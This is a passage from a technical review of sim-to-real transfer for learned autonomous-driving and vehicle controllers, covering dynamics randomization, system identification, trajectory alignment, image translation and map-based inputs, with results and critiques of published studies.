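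Both systems had to stay on an indoor track and avoid two obstacles. They completed an easy layout in every set-up. The table shows the number of failures, meaning collisions or departures from the track, in two other tests. One used a harder layout with an obstacle on a bend and another just after it, and the other took place in a second room with a different track.

| System and test | All simulated | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality | All real |
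|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, hard layout | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, second room | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, hard layout | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, second room | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The simulated images caused the end-to-end failures in the hard layout. Replacing the simulated car with the real one made no difference, but replacing the simulated images with mostly real ones removed every failure. In this case, the simulator made the system look worse than it was.

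In the second room, the simulator made the same system look better than it was. Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute the real failures to the room's unfamiliar appearance. But they didn't run the vehicle-in-the-loop set-up there, so the fully simulated and fully real runs differ in both the images and the car. The evidence that the car wasn't responsible is indirect. The modular system drove the same car through the same room without failing. The simulated images of that room were also unlike the network's training images, yet the network completed all three simulated runs, so unfamiliar images don't always cause failure.

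For the modular system in the hard layout, the researchers added a test that bypassed the LiDAR and gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles. The real car completed all eight of these runs, up from four of eight with LiDAR. If the true positions made no difference, all four failures would fall among the LiDAR runs about 4 percent of the time. The simulated car completed every run in both conditions. The Fréchet distance between the simulated and real paths, which is the largest gap between them when their points are matched in order as closely as possible, fell from 1.37 m to 0.25 m.

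This is good evidence that the failures depended on finding the obstacles. Lambertenghi and colleagues say that the obstacles came into view late, which leaves a car less room to steer around them, so the real car's dynamics may have contributed by using up some of that room. In the vehicle-in-the-loop set-up, the real car failed twice in eight runs with simulated LiDAR, but it hit a different obstacle and left the track in a different place than in the real-world failures. A set-up can reproduce part of the real-world failure count through failures with different causes, so engineers should compare where the failures happen as well as how many there are.

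The study can't measure the interaction between the two mismatches because none of its set-ups combines real inputs with simulated dynamics. The modular system's success rate in the hard layout fell from 100 percent with everything simulated to 75 percent with the real car and simulated inputs, and to 50 percent with everything real. If real LiDAR with simulated dynamics had also given 75 percent, there would be no interaction. If it had given 100 percent, the interaction would account for 25 of the 50 percentage points lost.

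Lambertenghi and colleagues also tested the dynamics without camera or LiDAR by making the real and simulated cars follow the same waypoints. The two paths differed by 0.07 m on a straight and by 0.38 m in sharp turns. Despite these differences, the car still avoided obstacles when it was given their true positions, and the researchers conclude that perception contributes more than actuation to the difference between simulated and real driving. That conclusion applies to a small, slow car that can stop in about 0.2 m. Braking and steering errors have more serious consequences at highway speed. Each condition also had only three to eight runs.

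### Separate gaps in traffic signal control

Researchers can run far more tests when a second simulator stands in for the real world. Al Rafi and colleagues trained traffic signal controllers in a simulator called CityFlow and tested them in another, SUMO, on ten road networks from five places. They first adjusted the simulators until average travel time under the same controller differed by no more than about 19 s between the two. They then changed the sensors, the timing of signal changes or how simulated people drove.

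The table gives the median increase in average travel time for one controller, a deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward of each possible signal and chooses the one with the highest estimate. The medians come from the published results for the individual networks. The last column covers all four levels of each change.

| Change in the test simulator | Mildest and harshest level | Increase at mildest | Increase at harshest | Overall median |
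|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signals change late | 20 s, 60 s | 404 s | 529 s | 466 s |
| Sensors cover less road | 100 m, 10 m | 135 s | 729 s | 322 s |
| Sensor readings are noisy | standard deviation 3, 20 | 43 s | 207 s | 102 s |
| Drivers and vehicles behave differently | light load, snow | 47 s | 218 s | 76 s |
| Detectors fail | 5%, 70% of lanes | 47 s | 606 s | 69 s |

Neither type of mismatch was consistently worse. Delay, a model mismatch, hurt performance the most overall, and even the shortest delay added more than six minutes to the typical trip. But changed driving behavior, also a model mismatch, did much less harm than a short detection range, which is a domain mismatch.

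The ranking also depends on which levels of each mismatch the researchers chose to test. Limiting the sensors to the last 10 m before the stop line worsened performance more than any of the four delays, of which the 40 s delay had the largest median, at 616 s. To rank the mismatches on a car, an engineer has to use the errors measured on that car.

Severity also varied with the road network and the controller. A 20 s delay added 108 s at one intersection in Ingolstadt and 2,053 s at one in Bullhead City. With a second controller, PressLight, the same delay added only 305 s at the Bullhead City intersection. Most of these results come from a single training run, so part of the difference between controllers could be due to chance.

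The Bullhead City result also shows how a model mismatch produces unfamiliar inputs. The sensors worked perfectly, but the late signals let the average queue grow to 446 vehicles. A controller trained to predict the traffic at the moment its command would take effect kept the average queue at 8 vehicles with the same delay. Queues of hundreds of vehicles must have been rare in a simulation where the average trip took 118 s. Someone who compared only the inputs would have found a large domain mismatch, although the researchers had changed only the delay.

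Al Rafi and colleagues combined several sensor faults in some tests but never combined a sensor fault with a delay or with changed driving behavior. Their results therefore measure the separate losses in a substitution test but not the interaction between them. In the robot navigation study *NavRL++*, combined disturbances reduced performance far more than any one tested alone, which suggests that the interaction can be substantial.

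### Stand-in simulators and replayed logs

A simulator that stands in for reality differs from the training simulator only in the ways that someone thought to include. If an engineer gives it slower brakes and noisier sensors, it still won't have an automatic brake function that the real car has but nobody knew about. A controller that passes this test can handle the known differences, which is useful to know, but it could still fail on the road.

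The engineer can add every measured difference to the simulator at once to check how much of the drop in performance they explain together. Suppose this lowers the simulated success rate in the invented example from 95 to 75 percent. The real vehicle succeeds in only 50 percent of drives, so the other 25 points must come from measurement errors or from differences that nobody has measured. If the simulated rate does fall to 50 percent, the engineer should still check that the crashes happen in the same situations as the real ones before accepting the explanation.

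Real inputs are difficult to combine with simulated dynamics, which is probably why this combination is often missing. Inputs can be replayed from a log, but they do not respond to the controller. If the controller brakes harder than the one in the recording, the gap in the replayed inputs still shrinks as it did in the recording. A difference in deceleration of 1 m/s² puts the car 0.5 m from its recorded position after one second and 12.5 m from it after five.

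Replay can therefore make a good controller look bad, because its corrections have no effect, and it can also hide a bad controller's errors. Suppose a controller always steers slightly too far to the left. On the road, the car would drift out of its lane, but in a replay the next recorded image still shows it in the center, so the controller's commands stay close to the recorded ones.

Replay can still show whether an input error changed a single command. The engineer can run the controller on a recorded input, run it again with one part corrected, such as a distance reading that was too long, and compare the two commands. If the correction changes a gentle braking command into a hard one, the sensor error affected the controller's decision at that moment. A closed-loop test is needed to find out whether harder braking would have prevented the crash.

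For a cruise controller, the engineer can limit the replay to logged data that the controlled car doesn't influence. The simulator takes the position of the car in front from the log, calculates the controlled car's position from the new commands, and subtracts one from the other to get the gap. Adding the measured sensor errors gives a reasonable approximation of real inputs with simulated dynamics. This method works as long as the driver in front would have behaved the same way whatever the controlled car did. That assumption is less plausible for a driver behind or one deciding whether to cut in.

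Camera images are harder to adjust because the whole view changes when the car moves. Generative models can make simulated images look more realistic, but Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that these models can also add errors. Another option is to keep the real sensors and make the real car behave like the simulated one. If the brakes deliver 80 percent of each command, software between the controller and the brakes can increase a command of 3 m/s² to 3.75 m/s², so the car slows as it did in simulation. The software can't remove a delay, because it would have to receive each command before the controller sent it.

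## Correcting for actuators and dynamics that differ from the simulator

If a vehicle's brakes are always 20 percent weaker than the simulated ones, increasing every brake command makes up for the difference, but few faults are that simple. Changing the command cannot remove a delay or get more force from brakes already at their limit, and tire friction can change when it rains. To choose a correction, an engineer needs to know whether the fault stays constant and whether the real vehicle can physically do what the simulated one did.

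### Fitting the simulator to the vehicle

System identification means choosing a simulator's parameters so that its predictions match recorded driving. If f is the simulator's model of the car and p is the list of unknown parameters, the engineer looks for the p that minimizes the sum of squared one-step errors,

Σ ( sₜ₊₁ − f(sₜ, aₜ; p) )².

Li and colleagues use this method to fit the part of their model that describes the car. Step tests give good starting values for the delay, time constant and gain.

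The engineer then retrains the controller in the corrected simulator. The earlier step test gave a delay of 0.2 s, a time constant of 0.3 s and a gain of 0.8. With these values, a car braking from 15 m/s with a constant command of 3 m/s² needs about 54 m to stop, whereas the original simulator predicted 37.5 m. A controller trained on the longer distance learns to brake earlier. It also needs its pending commands as inputs, since they are part of the state when an actuator responds late.

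The driving in the log limits how accurate the fit can be. Tires with a friction coefficient of 0.8 can slow a car at up to 7.8 m/s², and on a wet road with a coefficient of 0.5, at up to 4.9 m/s². A car that brakes at 3 m/s² behaves almost identically on both surfaces, so a log of gentle driving contains almost no information about friction. Logging hard braking on a closed track would provide that information.

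Errors in some parameters can also have the same effect. A car whose brakes deliver 80 percent of their modeled force slows down at the same rate as a car that is 25 percent heavier than modeled. If the engineer corrects the brake force when the real cause was a full load of passengers, the simulator will underestimate the car's braking once the passengers get out.

Steinecker and colleagues object that fitted models apply to one vehicle, are hard to validate across operating conditions, and are sensitive to changes in mass, tires and road surface. A digital twin, a detailed simulation of one particular vehicle, can narrow the gap further but takes a lot of engineering and computing to build and maintain. These objections are strongest for friction and weaker for a delay in the control software, which probably stays the same until someone updates the software.

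Retraining isn't always necessary. Li and colleagues describe a way to keep the controller and translate its commands. A model of the training car predicts the state that each command would have produced, and an inverted model of the actual car finds the command that produces the same state:

a′ = f_actual⁻¹( s, f_training(s, a) ).

For brakes that are always too weak, this increases the command. But the actual car has to be able to reach the state. If the training car could turn its front wheels by 40° and the actual car can turn them by only 20°, no command will turn the actual car's wheels by 30°. In simulations, Li and colleagues scaled the car's mass and maximum steering angle by factors from 0.5 to 1.5, and they concluded that adjusting commands is not enough when the dynamics change drastically. The controller then has to plan a different maneuver, such as a wider turn, which requires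 training with the actual car's limit.

### Training over a range of dynamics

Dynamics randomization is the usual choice when engineers can't measure a parameter or expect it to change. At the start of each simulated drive, the training program draws the parameters ξ from a distribution ρ and keeps them for the whole drive. Training then maximizes the average over all these simulated vehicles,

J(π) = E over ξ ~ ρ of [ J_ξ(π) ].

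A weak brake stays weak for an entire drive, so the controller gets practice with persistent errors. The independent noise in the roundabout experiments provided very little of this practice.

A controller trained to handle a range of dynamics becomes more cautious. Suppose that full braking slows a car at anywhere from 1.5 to 3 m/s², and the controller cannot tell how strong a given car's brakes are. From 15 m/s, the strongest brakes stop the car in 37.5 m and the weakest in 75 m. If the reward penalizes a collision much more than a slow approach, the controller learns to start braking 75 m from the queue in every car, even though a car with the strongest brakes could wait another 37.5 m.

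*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) proves that some loss is unavoidable when a controller can't distinguish between systems that need different actions. For example, two cars may be in the same state, but braking is better by an amount δ for the first and coasting is better by δ for the second. A controller that can't tell them apart and brakes with probability p loses at least (1 − p)δ on the first car and pδ on the second. The larger of these losses is at least δ/2, however much the controller is trained.

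The caution may not be enough if the real brakes are weaker than any in the range. If they deliver only 1.2 m/s², the car needs 94 m to stop, and a controller that starts braking at 75 m hits the queue at 6.7 m/s. Widening the range would cover weaker brakes but make the controller more cautious on every ordinary car.

One remedy is to give the controller the parameters as an extra input. Li and colleagues do this in simulation by supplying the ratio of each altered parameter to its original value, so the controller can brake early only when the brakes are weak. On a real car, someone would have to measure those ratios first.

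### Simulated racing with slippery tires

*TC-Driver* (Ghignone, Baumann and colleagues, 2022) compared three controllers on a simulated 1:10-scale race car under conditions outside the training range. An end-to-end network received the car's motion and its position relative to the track. A trajectory-conditioned network also received 30 points of a racing line that a conventional planner had computed in advance, and it lost reward for straying from that line. The third was a model predictive controller, which plans ahead with a model of the car.

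The researchers trained both networks by drawing a new friction coefficient for each simulated drive from a normal distribution with mean 1.05 and standard deviation 0.0375. For the test, they lowered the mean by 0.2, more than five standard deviations, and drew 21 values. The model predictive controller kept its original friction coefficient.

| Driver | Crashes in 21 laps | Average time of completed laps |
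|---|---|---|
| End-to-end network | 20 (95.24%) | 59.0 s |
| Trajectory-conditioned network | 3 (14.29%) | 53.5 s |
| Model predictive controller | 8 (38.10%) | 46.3 s |

Randomized friction did not protect the end-to-end network, which completed only one lap. That network also drove poorly at normal friction, crashing in 24 to 62 percent of laps on three unfamiliar tracks. The published comparison doesn't include a network trained at constant friction, so it can't show how much the randomization helped the trajectory-conditioned driver.

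The difference in crashes between that driver and the model predictive controller could be due to chance. If both had the same true crash rate, a gap of at least five crashes would still occur in about 16 percent of such tests. Speed may also explain part of the difference. The trajectory-conditioned driver took 16 percent longer per lap, and the grip a car needs in a bend grows with the square of its speed. On the same line at that average pace, it would need about 25 percent less grip, which is more than the 19 percent the test removed on average. Ghignone and colleagues say the result does not mean that learning is superior to model predictive control, which could update its own friction estimate.

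### Leaving the tracking to a conventional controller

In another approach, the learned part plans where the car should go, and a conventional feedback controller finds the commands that take it there. Müller and colleagues similarly separated planning from vehicle dynamics for their 1/5-scale truck. The trajectory-alignment method of Steinecker and colleagues applies the idea to a full-size car in five steps.

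1. A network learns to follow random, noisy paths in a very simple simulator. The simulated car has no mass and its tires never slip. The network commands acceleration, up to 2 m/s² in either direction, and the rate at which the steering angle changes.
2. The researchers run this controller, record a million examples of its driving, and train a second network to predict the next four seconds of commands. It predicts ten commands at a time, and each batch builds on the one before. The resulting 40 commands, applied to the simple model, give a predicted trajectory.
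3. On the road, the onboard computer starts a virtual car from the real car's position and speed. Every 0.1 s, the virtual car carries out the first of the 40 commands.
4. A Stanley controller, a standard steering rule that corrects errors in heading and sideways position, keeps the real car on the virtual car's path.
5. A second feedback rule keeps the real car one time step behind the virtual one.

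The rule in the last step is

a_real = a_virtual + 1.5 × (position error) + 1.0 × (speed error).

If the real car still gets ahead of the virtual car, the virtual car advances two steps at once. If the real car falls more than two steps behind, the virtual car waits for one step.

Suppose the brakes deliver 80 percent of every command and the virtual car brakes at 2 m/s² from 10 m/s. Without feedback from the two error terms, the real car would be 5 m too far forward when the virtual car stopped. With it, the position error settles at about 0.33 m, where the feedback adds just enough braking to make up for the weak brakes. This correction requires spare braking capacity, which is one reason to keep the simulated limits conservative, as Steinecker and colleagues did.

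Feedback is less effective against delay, because it responds to errors that have already changed. With these two gains, an otherwise perfect car would oscillate with growing amplitude once the delay exceeded roughly half a second.

The researchers drove a real automated car, MuCAR-4, along a paved 1.9 km route at up to 11 m/s. They report one drive.

| Difference between real and virtual car | Mean | Maximum |
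|---|---|---|
| Along the path | 6.8 cm | 50.0 cm |
| Sideways | 2.9 cm | 18.5 cm |
| Speed | 0.11 m/s | 0.71 m/s |

All three maxima occurred as the car set off, and the sideways error stayed below 10 cm after that. The virtual car waited several times in the first three seconds and jumped ahead several times just before the final stop. Waits and jumps would be expected at low speed, because the permitted error is the distance travelled in one time step, which is 1 m at 10 m/s but only 10 cm at 1 m/s.

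This is good evidence that a real car can follow a plan made for a much simpler virtual car. It is little evidence of how well the real car drove, because the errors are relative to the virtual car and Steinecker and colleagues did not analyze the quality of the learned driving. They also tested no other controller for comparison. A drive on one paved surface is not enough to support their claim that the method is robust to changes in tires, friction and weather.

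The method will probably fail when the real car can't carry out the plan. On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, the car can brake at only about 1 m/s². From 10 m/s, the virtual car stops in 25 m, while the real one needs about 51 m. Once the virtual car has stopped, moving it forward two steps has no effect. Steinecker and colleagues acknowledge that their simple model would fail if the car drifted, and suggest restarting the virtual car from the real car's position when the sideways error becomes too large.

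Learning to choose targets can also take longer than learning to output commands. Li and colleagues trained a network in simulation to output target states for a feedback controller. On a roundabout, the network made do with a mediocre strategy for its first million steps, but it eventually reached its destination more often than a similar network that output commands directly.

### Adding a learned correction to a model-based controller

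Many vehicles already have a controller designed from equations. It may be easier to train a network to correct that controller than to replace it. The vehicle then receives the sum

u = u_model + u_learned.

*Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara, 2026) applied this to the shaking that follows a sudden change in a car's driving force. Gears have a small clearance between their teeth, called backlash. When the force reverses, the teeth separate briefly and then collide. The model-based part was an H₂ controller. It minimizes the average effect of disturbances on a linear model, which can't represent backlash.

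The researchers trained a small network in simulation while varying two masses, three damping coefficients and the clearance by up to 50 percent. Its inputs included the H₂ controller's command. They then ran the network unchanged on a test bench that reproduces a powertrain with three moving masses and a linear motor. The table gives the average tracking error. Lower is better, and only figures in the same row are comparable.

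| Test | H₂ controller alone | Network alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, linear model exactly right | 0.589 | 0.979 | 0.796 |
| Simulation, 100 random powertrains | 0.646 | 0.950 | 0.700 |
| Simulation, extreme parameter values | 1.670 | 1.478 | 1.091 |
| Test bench, 5 mm clearance | 0.263 | 0.400 | 0.234 |
| Test bench, 7.5 mm clearance | 0.369 | 0.546 | 0.361 |

In simulation, the correction makes control worse when the model is right and slightly worse on average across random powertrains, but much better at the extremes. On the bench, it reduced the error by 11 percent with the smaller clearance and by only 2 percent with the larger one. In the recordings, the network's output opposed the H₂ command just after the force changed and the clearance opened. This slowed the motor, so the parts met more gently.

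The network on its own performed worst on the bench. Yonezawa and colleagues attribute this partly to randomization too broad for it to learn each correction well, and partly to effects missing from the simulator, probably nonlinear springs and motor friction. Training randomized six parameters, but none of them covered these effects, so the network wasn't trained to correct for them.

This design lets engineers cap the learned part. Yonezawa and colleagues prove that the system's motion eventually stays within a region whose size grows in proportion to that cap, and conclude that the network cannot destabilize the system. But the proof assumes a fixed upper limit on the model mismatch. Errors in mass or damping have larger effects when the motion is larger, so that limit holds only while the system stays in its normal operating region. The guarantee is useful for choosing the cap, but it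 doesn't cover a vehicle that has already left that region.

### Estimating the dynamics while driving

A controller could avoid much of the caution that comes with randomization if it identified the car's dynamics during the drive. Han and Feng do this with an encoder, a network trained to summarize the dynamics in a short list of numbers, z. The encoder computes z from a set of recorded transitions, each containing a state, a command, the next state, and the resulting reward and safety cost. The controller receives z as an additional input, so it can respond differently to weak and strong brakes without a change to its weights.

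Each transition yields a Gaussian estimate of z, and the encoder multiplies these estimates together. If the estimates are equally precise, the standard deviation after 100 transitions is a tenth of what it is after one. At the start of a drive there are no transitions, so z is little more than a guess.

To stay safe during this period, the method adjusts how pessimistic the controller is. In training, a second network learns the whole distribution of future safety cost. On the road, a risk level η between 0 and 1 determines which part of that distribution counts:

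Q_η = average cost over the worst (1 − η) share of outcomes.

At η = 0.9, only the worst tenth of outcomes counts. If Q_η for the proposed command exceeds the permitted cost, the program moves the command toward one with a lower Q_η. As transitions accumulate, η falls and the controller becomes less cautious. According to the paper's safety theorem, the expected cost stays within the limit if

(cost saved by caution) ≥ L × (expected error in z),

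where L measures how strongly the cost depends on z. Han and Feng estimate all these quantities in simulation beforehand.

Their driving test was also entirely simulated. An automated car had to damp speed oscillations in a line of vehicles, with a limit of 20 on the safety cost. The table shows average results under changed dynamics.

| Training method | Reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed set of dynamics | 284 | 31.0 |
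| Randomized dynamics | 405 | 21.6 |
| Adversarial disturbance of inputs | 366 | 27.8 |
| Pessimistic bound on the cost (*SPiDR*) | 280 | 18.5 |
| Estimated dynamics and adjustable risk | 365 | 16.8 |

Only the last two methods kept the average cost within the limit, and the new one earned the higher reward of these two. Randomized dynamics earned the most reward overall and exceeded the cost limit only slightly. Rewards varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 161 to 276, so the ranking by reward is less certain than the ranking by cost.

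The theory assumes that the real vehicle lies within the training range. Braking strength ranged from 0.5 to 1.0 times its default in training, but from 0.2 to 0.5 times in the test. The controller's success in the test is encouraging, although the theorem doesn't cover those conditions.

One weakness of the method is that it lowers η according to the number of transitions, regardless of how informative they are. Driving at a steady speed provides almost no information about the brakes, so the controller could become less cautious after a quiet stretch of road and still have a poor estimate of braking in its first emergency. The theory also assumes fixed dynamics, and Han and Feng leave sudden changes, such as a patch of ice on a dry road, to future work.

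### Improving the controller on the real car

If the real vehicle behaves differently from any the engineers simulated, they can continue training the controller on the real vehicle. Ordinary policy gradient methods need far too much driving for this. *Enabling Efficient, Reliable Real-World Reinforcement Learning with Approximate Physics-Based Models* (Westenbroek, Levy and Fridovich-Keil, 2023) shows how to use a rough model to reduce the driving to minutes.

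The car drives with its current controller while a computer records the real states and commands. The computer uses the model only to estimate how a small change in each command would have altered the states that followed, because the recording already contains the path the car took. From these estimates, it calculates how to change the controller's weights to earn more reward, and the car drives again.

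Errors in the estimates can still grow over time. Suppose a disturbance grows by a factor of 1.1 per step, but the model uses a factor of 1.2. After 20 steps, the disturbance is 6.7 times its original size, while the model's estimate is 38 times. The researchers therefore put a feedback controller between the network and the car. If feedback lowers the true factor to 0.6 and the model's to 0.7, both the disturbance and its estimate nearly vanish within 20 steps, so the model's error has little effect.

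Westenbroek and colleagues tested the method on a real 1/10-scale car that had to follow a figure-eight at about 3.4 m/s. Their model ignored drag, motor delay, the correct scaling of the commands, and a steering bias that kept the car from driving straight. After eight rounds of 16.5 s (2.2 minutes in total), the car followed the figure much more closely. They show this in a plot of the car's path but report no tracking error. They compared the method with other learning algorithms only in simulation, where it improved faster.

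The feedback controller must stabilize the real car from the beginning, and the theory doesn't establish how much mismatch the controller can tolerate. The car also drives with an imperfect controller while it learns. This is acceptable for a small car in a test area, but a full-size car would need a closed track and a safety driver.

### Matching the correction to the fault

Measuring the vehicle is worthwhile even for an engineer who plans to randomize, because the controller does not need to be more conservative to allow for a measured, constant value. If a vehicle has several faults, it makes sense to correct constant delays and gains first, then randomize only what still varies.

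| Measured fault | Correction to try first | When it falls short | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant delay | Add the delay to the simulator, give the controller its pending commands, and retrain | The delay varies from drive to drive | Simulated traffic signals, with a controller trained to allow for the delay |
| Wrong gain | Rescale the command, or have a feedback controller track a planned path | The actuator has no force in reserve | Full-size and 1/10-scale cars, with several other errors present |
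| Saturation | Put the real limit in the simulator and retrain, so that the controller plans gentler maneuvers | The task requires more than the actuator can deliver | Simulation |
| Changing friction | Train over a range of friction values, and estimate friction during the drive | Friction leaves the range or changes suddenly | Simulation |

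## Correcting for inputs outside the training distribution

A controller that gives the wrong command because its inputs are unfamiliar will still do so after the brakes are repaired. An engineer can instead train the controller on those inputs, convert real inputs into a form that occurred in training, or detect unfamiliar inputs on the road and hand over to a simpler controller.

If the training drives lacked high closing speeds, the engineer can add queues of stopped traffic to the simulator and retrain. Camera images are harder to correct for because nobody can list everything that may look different on a real road. Most of those differences shouldn't change the command.

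### Randomizing images and sensors

In visual randomization, a network that relies on the color of the road loses reward whenever the color changes, so training favors features that stay useful, such as lane markings.

In *Sim-to-real reinforcement learning applied to end-to-end vehicle control*, Kalapos, Gór and colleagues (2020) tested this on a Duckiebot, a small two-wheeled robot that drives on a model road. Their network received the last three camera images, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and output a steering command. They trained one controller in the standard simulator and another with randomized lighting, textures, camera settings, road layouts and vehicle dynamics. They ran each controller on a real track and in a matching simulation, for up to 60 s at a time. The table gives averages over six runs.

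| | Randomized training | Standard training |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation: time on the road | 60 s | 60 s |
| Simulation: distance | 15.5 m | 15.0 m |
| Real track: time on the road | 54 s | 45 s |
| Real track: distance in both lanes | 15.6 m | 11.4 m |
| Real track: distance in the correct lane | 7.0 m | 8.4 m |

Almost nothing in the simulation results suggested that one controller would transfer better. On the real track, the randomized controller covered as much distance as in simulation, while the standard controller covered about a quarter less. But the randomized controller drove more than half of that distance in the wrong lane. Kalapos and colleagues explain that it drifted across in sharp turns and then returned, whereas the standard controller usually made more serious mistakes. Drifting across would also be serious on a road with oncoming traffic.

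The experiment also can't show how much of the gain came from the images, because the training varied the dynamics at the same time. A third controller, trained with randomized images and fixed dynamics, would have separated the two effects.

Randomization needs no real data, but it needs a simulator that can produce the right variations, and it fails when the real world contains a variation that nobody included. Its drawbacks depend on what the engineer varies. The correct command is the same for a red car and a blue one, so varying the color makes training longer without making the controller more cautious. Varying the accuracy of a distance sensor does make the controller more cautious. If readings may be up to 10 percent too long, a controller that needs 37.5 m to stop has to start braking at a reading of about 41 m, even on cars whose sensors are accurate.

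Like weak brakes, persistent sensor errors such as a tilted camera or delayed readings should stay the same throughout a simulated drive.

### Translating between simulated and real images

Another approach is to learn how simulated and real images correspond. Bewley, Rigley and colleagues (2018) did this at Wayve, a British automated driving company, in *Learning to Drive from Simulation without Real World Labels*. They had about 60,000 simulated images, each labelled with a simulated expert driver's steering command, and about 58,000 unlabelled real images. No real image showed the same scene as a simulated one.

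Their system has an encoder E for each kind of image, which compresses the image into a list of numbers, and a decoder G for each kind, which turns such a list back into an image. Encoding a real image and decoding it with the simulation's decoder gives a translation:

translated image = G_sim( E_real( real image ) ).

The controller C computes the steering from the compressed list, C(E_real(real image)), not from the translated image, so the two encoders have to describe similar scenes with similar numbers. Several training penalties encourage this. They apply when an image translated to the other kind and back differs from the original, when a separate network can tell translated images from genuine ones, and when the steering for a simulated image differs from the expert's. Removing the first penalty nearly tripled the steering error on recorded real images.

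The controller was tested on a 250 m private road at 10 km/h, with a safety driver who intervened when necessary. The steering errors in the table were measured on recorded real images and are scaled so that full steering is 1.

| Method | Average steering error | Distance per intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Always steer straight | 0.019 | 23 m |
| Train in simulation, no translation | 0.265 | 9 m |
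| Translate real images to simulated ones while driving | 0.261 | 10 m |
| Train on simulated images translated to look real | 0.059 | 28 m |
| Align the network's features for both kinds of image | 0.032 | 15 m |
| Shared encoding | 0.081 | no intervention in 3 km |

Without translation, the simulation-trained network did worse than always steering straight. The shared encoding was the only method that could drive the road. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, although each of the other methods drove only one lap. Anyone choosing a method by its error on recorded images would have rejected the shared encoding, which had only the fourth-lowest error. Most of the road is nearly straight, so a car that always steers straight has a small average error but still leaves the road at the first bend.

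The method needs real images from the place where the car will drive, so the rural test doesn't show that the controller could handle an unfamiliar road. Bewley and colleagues also drove on side streets in Cambridge but didn't report an intervention rate. They found that the car could typically drive if and only if the translation succeeded. When the system translated a parked car into a footpath, the safety driver had to take over.

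Later work used large pretrained image generators. *Sim2Real Diffusion* (Samak, Samak et al., 2025) translates each real camera image into the simulator's style while the vehicle drives. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in several steps, redraws the camera image, guided by a short text and one sample image from the simulator. The driving network receives the redrawn image and needs no retraining. Adapting the diffusion model to a new simulator takes 5 to 10 simulated images and at most about 20 minutes.

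The researchers compared this method with visual randomization and with CycleGAN, an older translation method that also learns from unpaired images. They drove a small car on an indoor track and a larger one on outdoor sidewalks, and ran ten trials for each combination.

| Vehicle and method | Images needed | Processing rate | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, randomization | 108,000 | 26 per second | 8 of 10 |
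| Small, CycleGAN | 3,400 | 19 per second | 9 of 10 |
| Small, diffusion | 10 | 7 per second | 9 of 10 |
| Larger, randomization | 192,000 | 22 per second | 6 of 10 |
| Larger, CycleGAN | 6,000 | 15 per second | 7 of 10 |
| Larger, diffusion | 10 | 6 per second | 9 of 10 |

Diffusion clearly needed the fewest new images, but its advantage in driving is less certain. If diffusion and randomization were equally good on the larger vehicle, a lead of at least three successes would still occur in about 15 percent of such comparisons. Samak and colleagues say their method closes more than 40 percent of the perceptual gap, but that figure measures image style, not how well the vehicle drives.

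The main drawback of diffusion is its speed. Its processing rate is measured in denoising steps, not whole images. Even if each image needed only one step, a car at 15 m/s would travel about 2.6 m between images, and in the researchers' tests a single step gave noisy, poorly adapted results. With more than 30 steps, the model started to add things that weren't in the original image, and one translated image of the track contained a basketball hoop and players. On a road, an added obstacle could cause needless braking, and a translation that erased a real obstacle could cause a crash.

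### Giving the controller a map instead of an image

Engineers can avoid realistic images by giving the controller a simpler description of the scene, such as a map of where the vehicle can drive. A simulator can produce this map directly, and on the road a separate perception system builds it from sensor data. The map leaves out colors and textures but keeps distances and the shape of the road. Müller and colleagues used this approach for their 1/5-scale truck in 2018.

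*MILER* (Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues, 2026) applied it to full-size vehicles on roads, gravel and grass. The controller receives the vehicle's motion, a rough route that may lead through obstacles, and a bird's-eye map, 60 m across, that marks each 25 cm cell as drivable, semi-drivable (such as tall grass), non-drivable or unknown. The simulator generates random maps with a technique that video games use for landscapes, so nobody has to model trees or sunlight. Training took a billion steps on 3,800 maps, or about 68 hours on one graphics processor.

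On the real car, the BEVFusion network combines camera images and LiDAR readings into the same kind of map. The controller's commands go to a virtual car, and feedback controllers keep the real car on the virtual car's path, as in the earlier trajectory-alignment work. The computer therefore has to shift and rotate the map to show the scene from the virtual car's position, which is easy with a map but difficult with a camera image.

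The researchers used one trained controller, without changes, on two vehicles weighing 1.8 and 2.5 tonnes. Together they drove 17.3 km on a 3 km test track with hairpin bends, poles, containers and short off-road stretches. They reached 33.6 km/h, and no human intervened. On its last lap, in rain and fading light, the heavier vehicle stopped at a narrow gap it had passed through on the previous lap. The perception system had marked too much of the gap as blocked.

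The stop shows that the domain mismatch moved from the controller to BEVFusion, which now has to handle rain. The controller can't correct a map that is wrong. MILER's map also leaves out moving vehicles and pedestrians, and it extends only 30 m ahead. Stopping from 40 km/h at the permitted braking would take about 36 m, which is probably why the controller never learned to drive much faster than it did in the tests.

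In another test, Steinecker and colleagues measured how much the perception system affected the driving. They drove both vehicles around an obstacle-free track, first with maps from each vehicle's own sensors and then with identical maps from a survey of the track. The vehicles' speeds at the same place differed by an average of 0.32 m/s with the sensor maps and 0.15 m/s with the identical maps, so roughly half of the difference came from the maps and the rest from the vehicles themselves. The test compares two real vehicles with each other, so it would not reveal an error that both shared.

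In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) built a similar system for a Ford van with a single camera. One network labels each pixel as road, vehicle, pedestrian and so on, and a geometric formula projects the labels onto a map of the ground. The formula assumes the ground is flat, and the map becomes less reliable farther from the van.

A separate part of the system handles the commands. The controller outputs a speed and a path curvature κ, and software computes the steering angle from the wheelbase L:

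steering angle = arctan(Lκ).

A vehicle with a 2.60 m wheelbase needs a steering angle of 7.4° to follow a curve with a 20 m radius, and one with a 2.86 m wheelbase needs 8.1°. The controller gives the same command in both vehicles.

The researchers first tried introducing the new inputs and commands together, but training was unstable. They therefore trained with the new commands and perfect simulated maps, then switched to maps from simulated camera images. The table shows the average simulation results for one of their controllers at the end of each stage.

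| Stage | Distance per drive | Share of drives with a collision | Collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|
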